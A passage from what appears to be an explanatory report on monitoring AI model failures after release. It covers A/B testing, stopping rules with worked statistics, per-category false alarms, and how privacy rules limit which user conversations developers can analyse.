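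An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new model over the same period. Both groups experience the same season and features, so a difference in their later prompts is evidence that people are responding to the model. The test can detect only what the developer measures, as the GPT-4o update showed. Detecting changes in rare failures also takes many graded responses. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 failures per 100,000 responses, the developer needs about 390,000 responses in each group, and more if a few users supply many of them.

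When developers refresh the test prompts, a change in the score could come from the model or from the prompts. They can separate the two effects by keeping the old prompts and running the new model on both sets. Suppose the old model failed on 2.0% of the old prompts, and the new model fails on 1.5% of the old prompts and 1.9% of the new ones. The new model is better on the same prompts, but the change in what people ask has cancelled most of the gain. Jahani and colleagues separated the two effects in the same way.

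Monitoring by category can reveal a change that the overall rate hides, such as a rise in self-harm failures while invented facts decline. With 20 independent categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one false alarm would occur in about 64% of weeks. Requiring stronger evidence for each alarm reduces false alarms but means real changes are detected later. The post-release check of the GPT-5.4 forecasts covered days 7 to 21 after release, so a developer who relied only on that schedule could leave a new failure in place for three weeks.

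A stopping rule sets in advance what result will halt a release. For example, a developer that accepts a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 and grades 20,000 responses a day might halt the release if it finds seven or more failures in one day.

| True rate per 100,000 | Expected failures found per day | Chance of stopping on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 11% |
| 50 | 10 | 87% |

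The rule would probably detect a fivefold increase on the first day, but it would take nine days on average to detect a doubling. Over a month, it would also stop an acceptable model about 13% of the time. Setting the threshold before release makes a bad result harder to explain away. For a failure that could cause serious injury, one confirmed case may be enough to justify stopping.

### Which conversations developers may use

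Privacy rules limit all of these practices. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers and identifiable information before they used any conversation. They also excluded some conversations entirely, such as temporary chats and business traffic. This protects people who expect more privacy, but it leaves failures in their conversations out of the forecast.

As with any untested traffic, testing the permitted conversations doesn't show how high the failure rate could be in the excluded ones. A developer could estimate that rate without reading the excluded conversations by having an automated grader process them and keep only the counts, if its contracts and the law allow this. It could also pay people to do similar tasks and agree to share the results.

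A change in privacy settings can look like a change in how people use a model. If an app makes its opt-out button easier to find, people with medical or legal questions may opt out first. The recorded share of such questions would then fall even if people asked them as often as before. Developers should therefore record changes to consent settings alongside changes to the model and the system prompt.

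Removing personal details can also change the test. If software deletes the tenant's address, the prompt may no longer show which country's deposit rules apply, and the model may respond with a question instead of the wrong deadline it would have given with the address included.

Limits on publication affect outside researchers most. Microsoft's Copilot conversations cannot be released, so Hicke and Tomlinson published their code and their classifications of WildChat instead. They also reported figures only for groups of more than 200 users. This makes individuals harder to identify, but results published under the same rule would not separately show a failure confined to a smaller group, such as speakers of a rare language.
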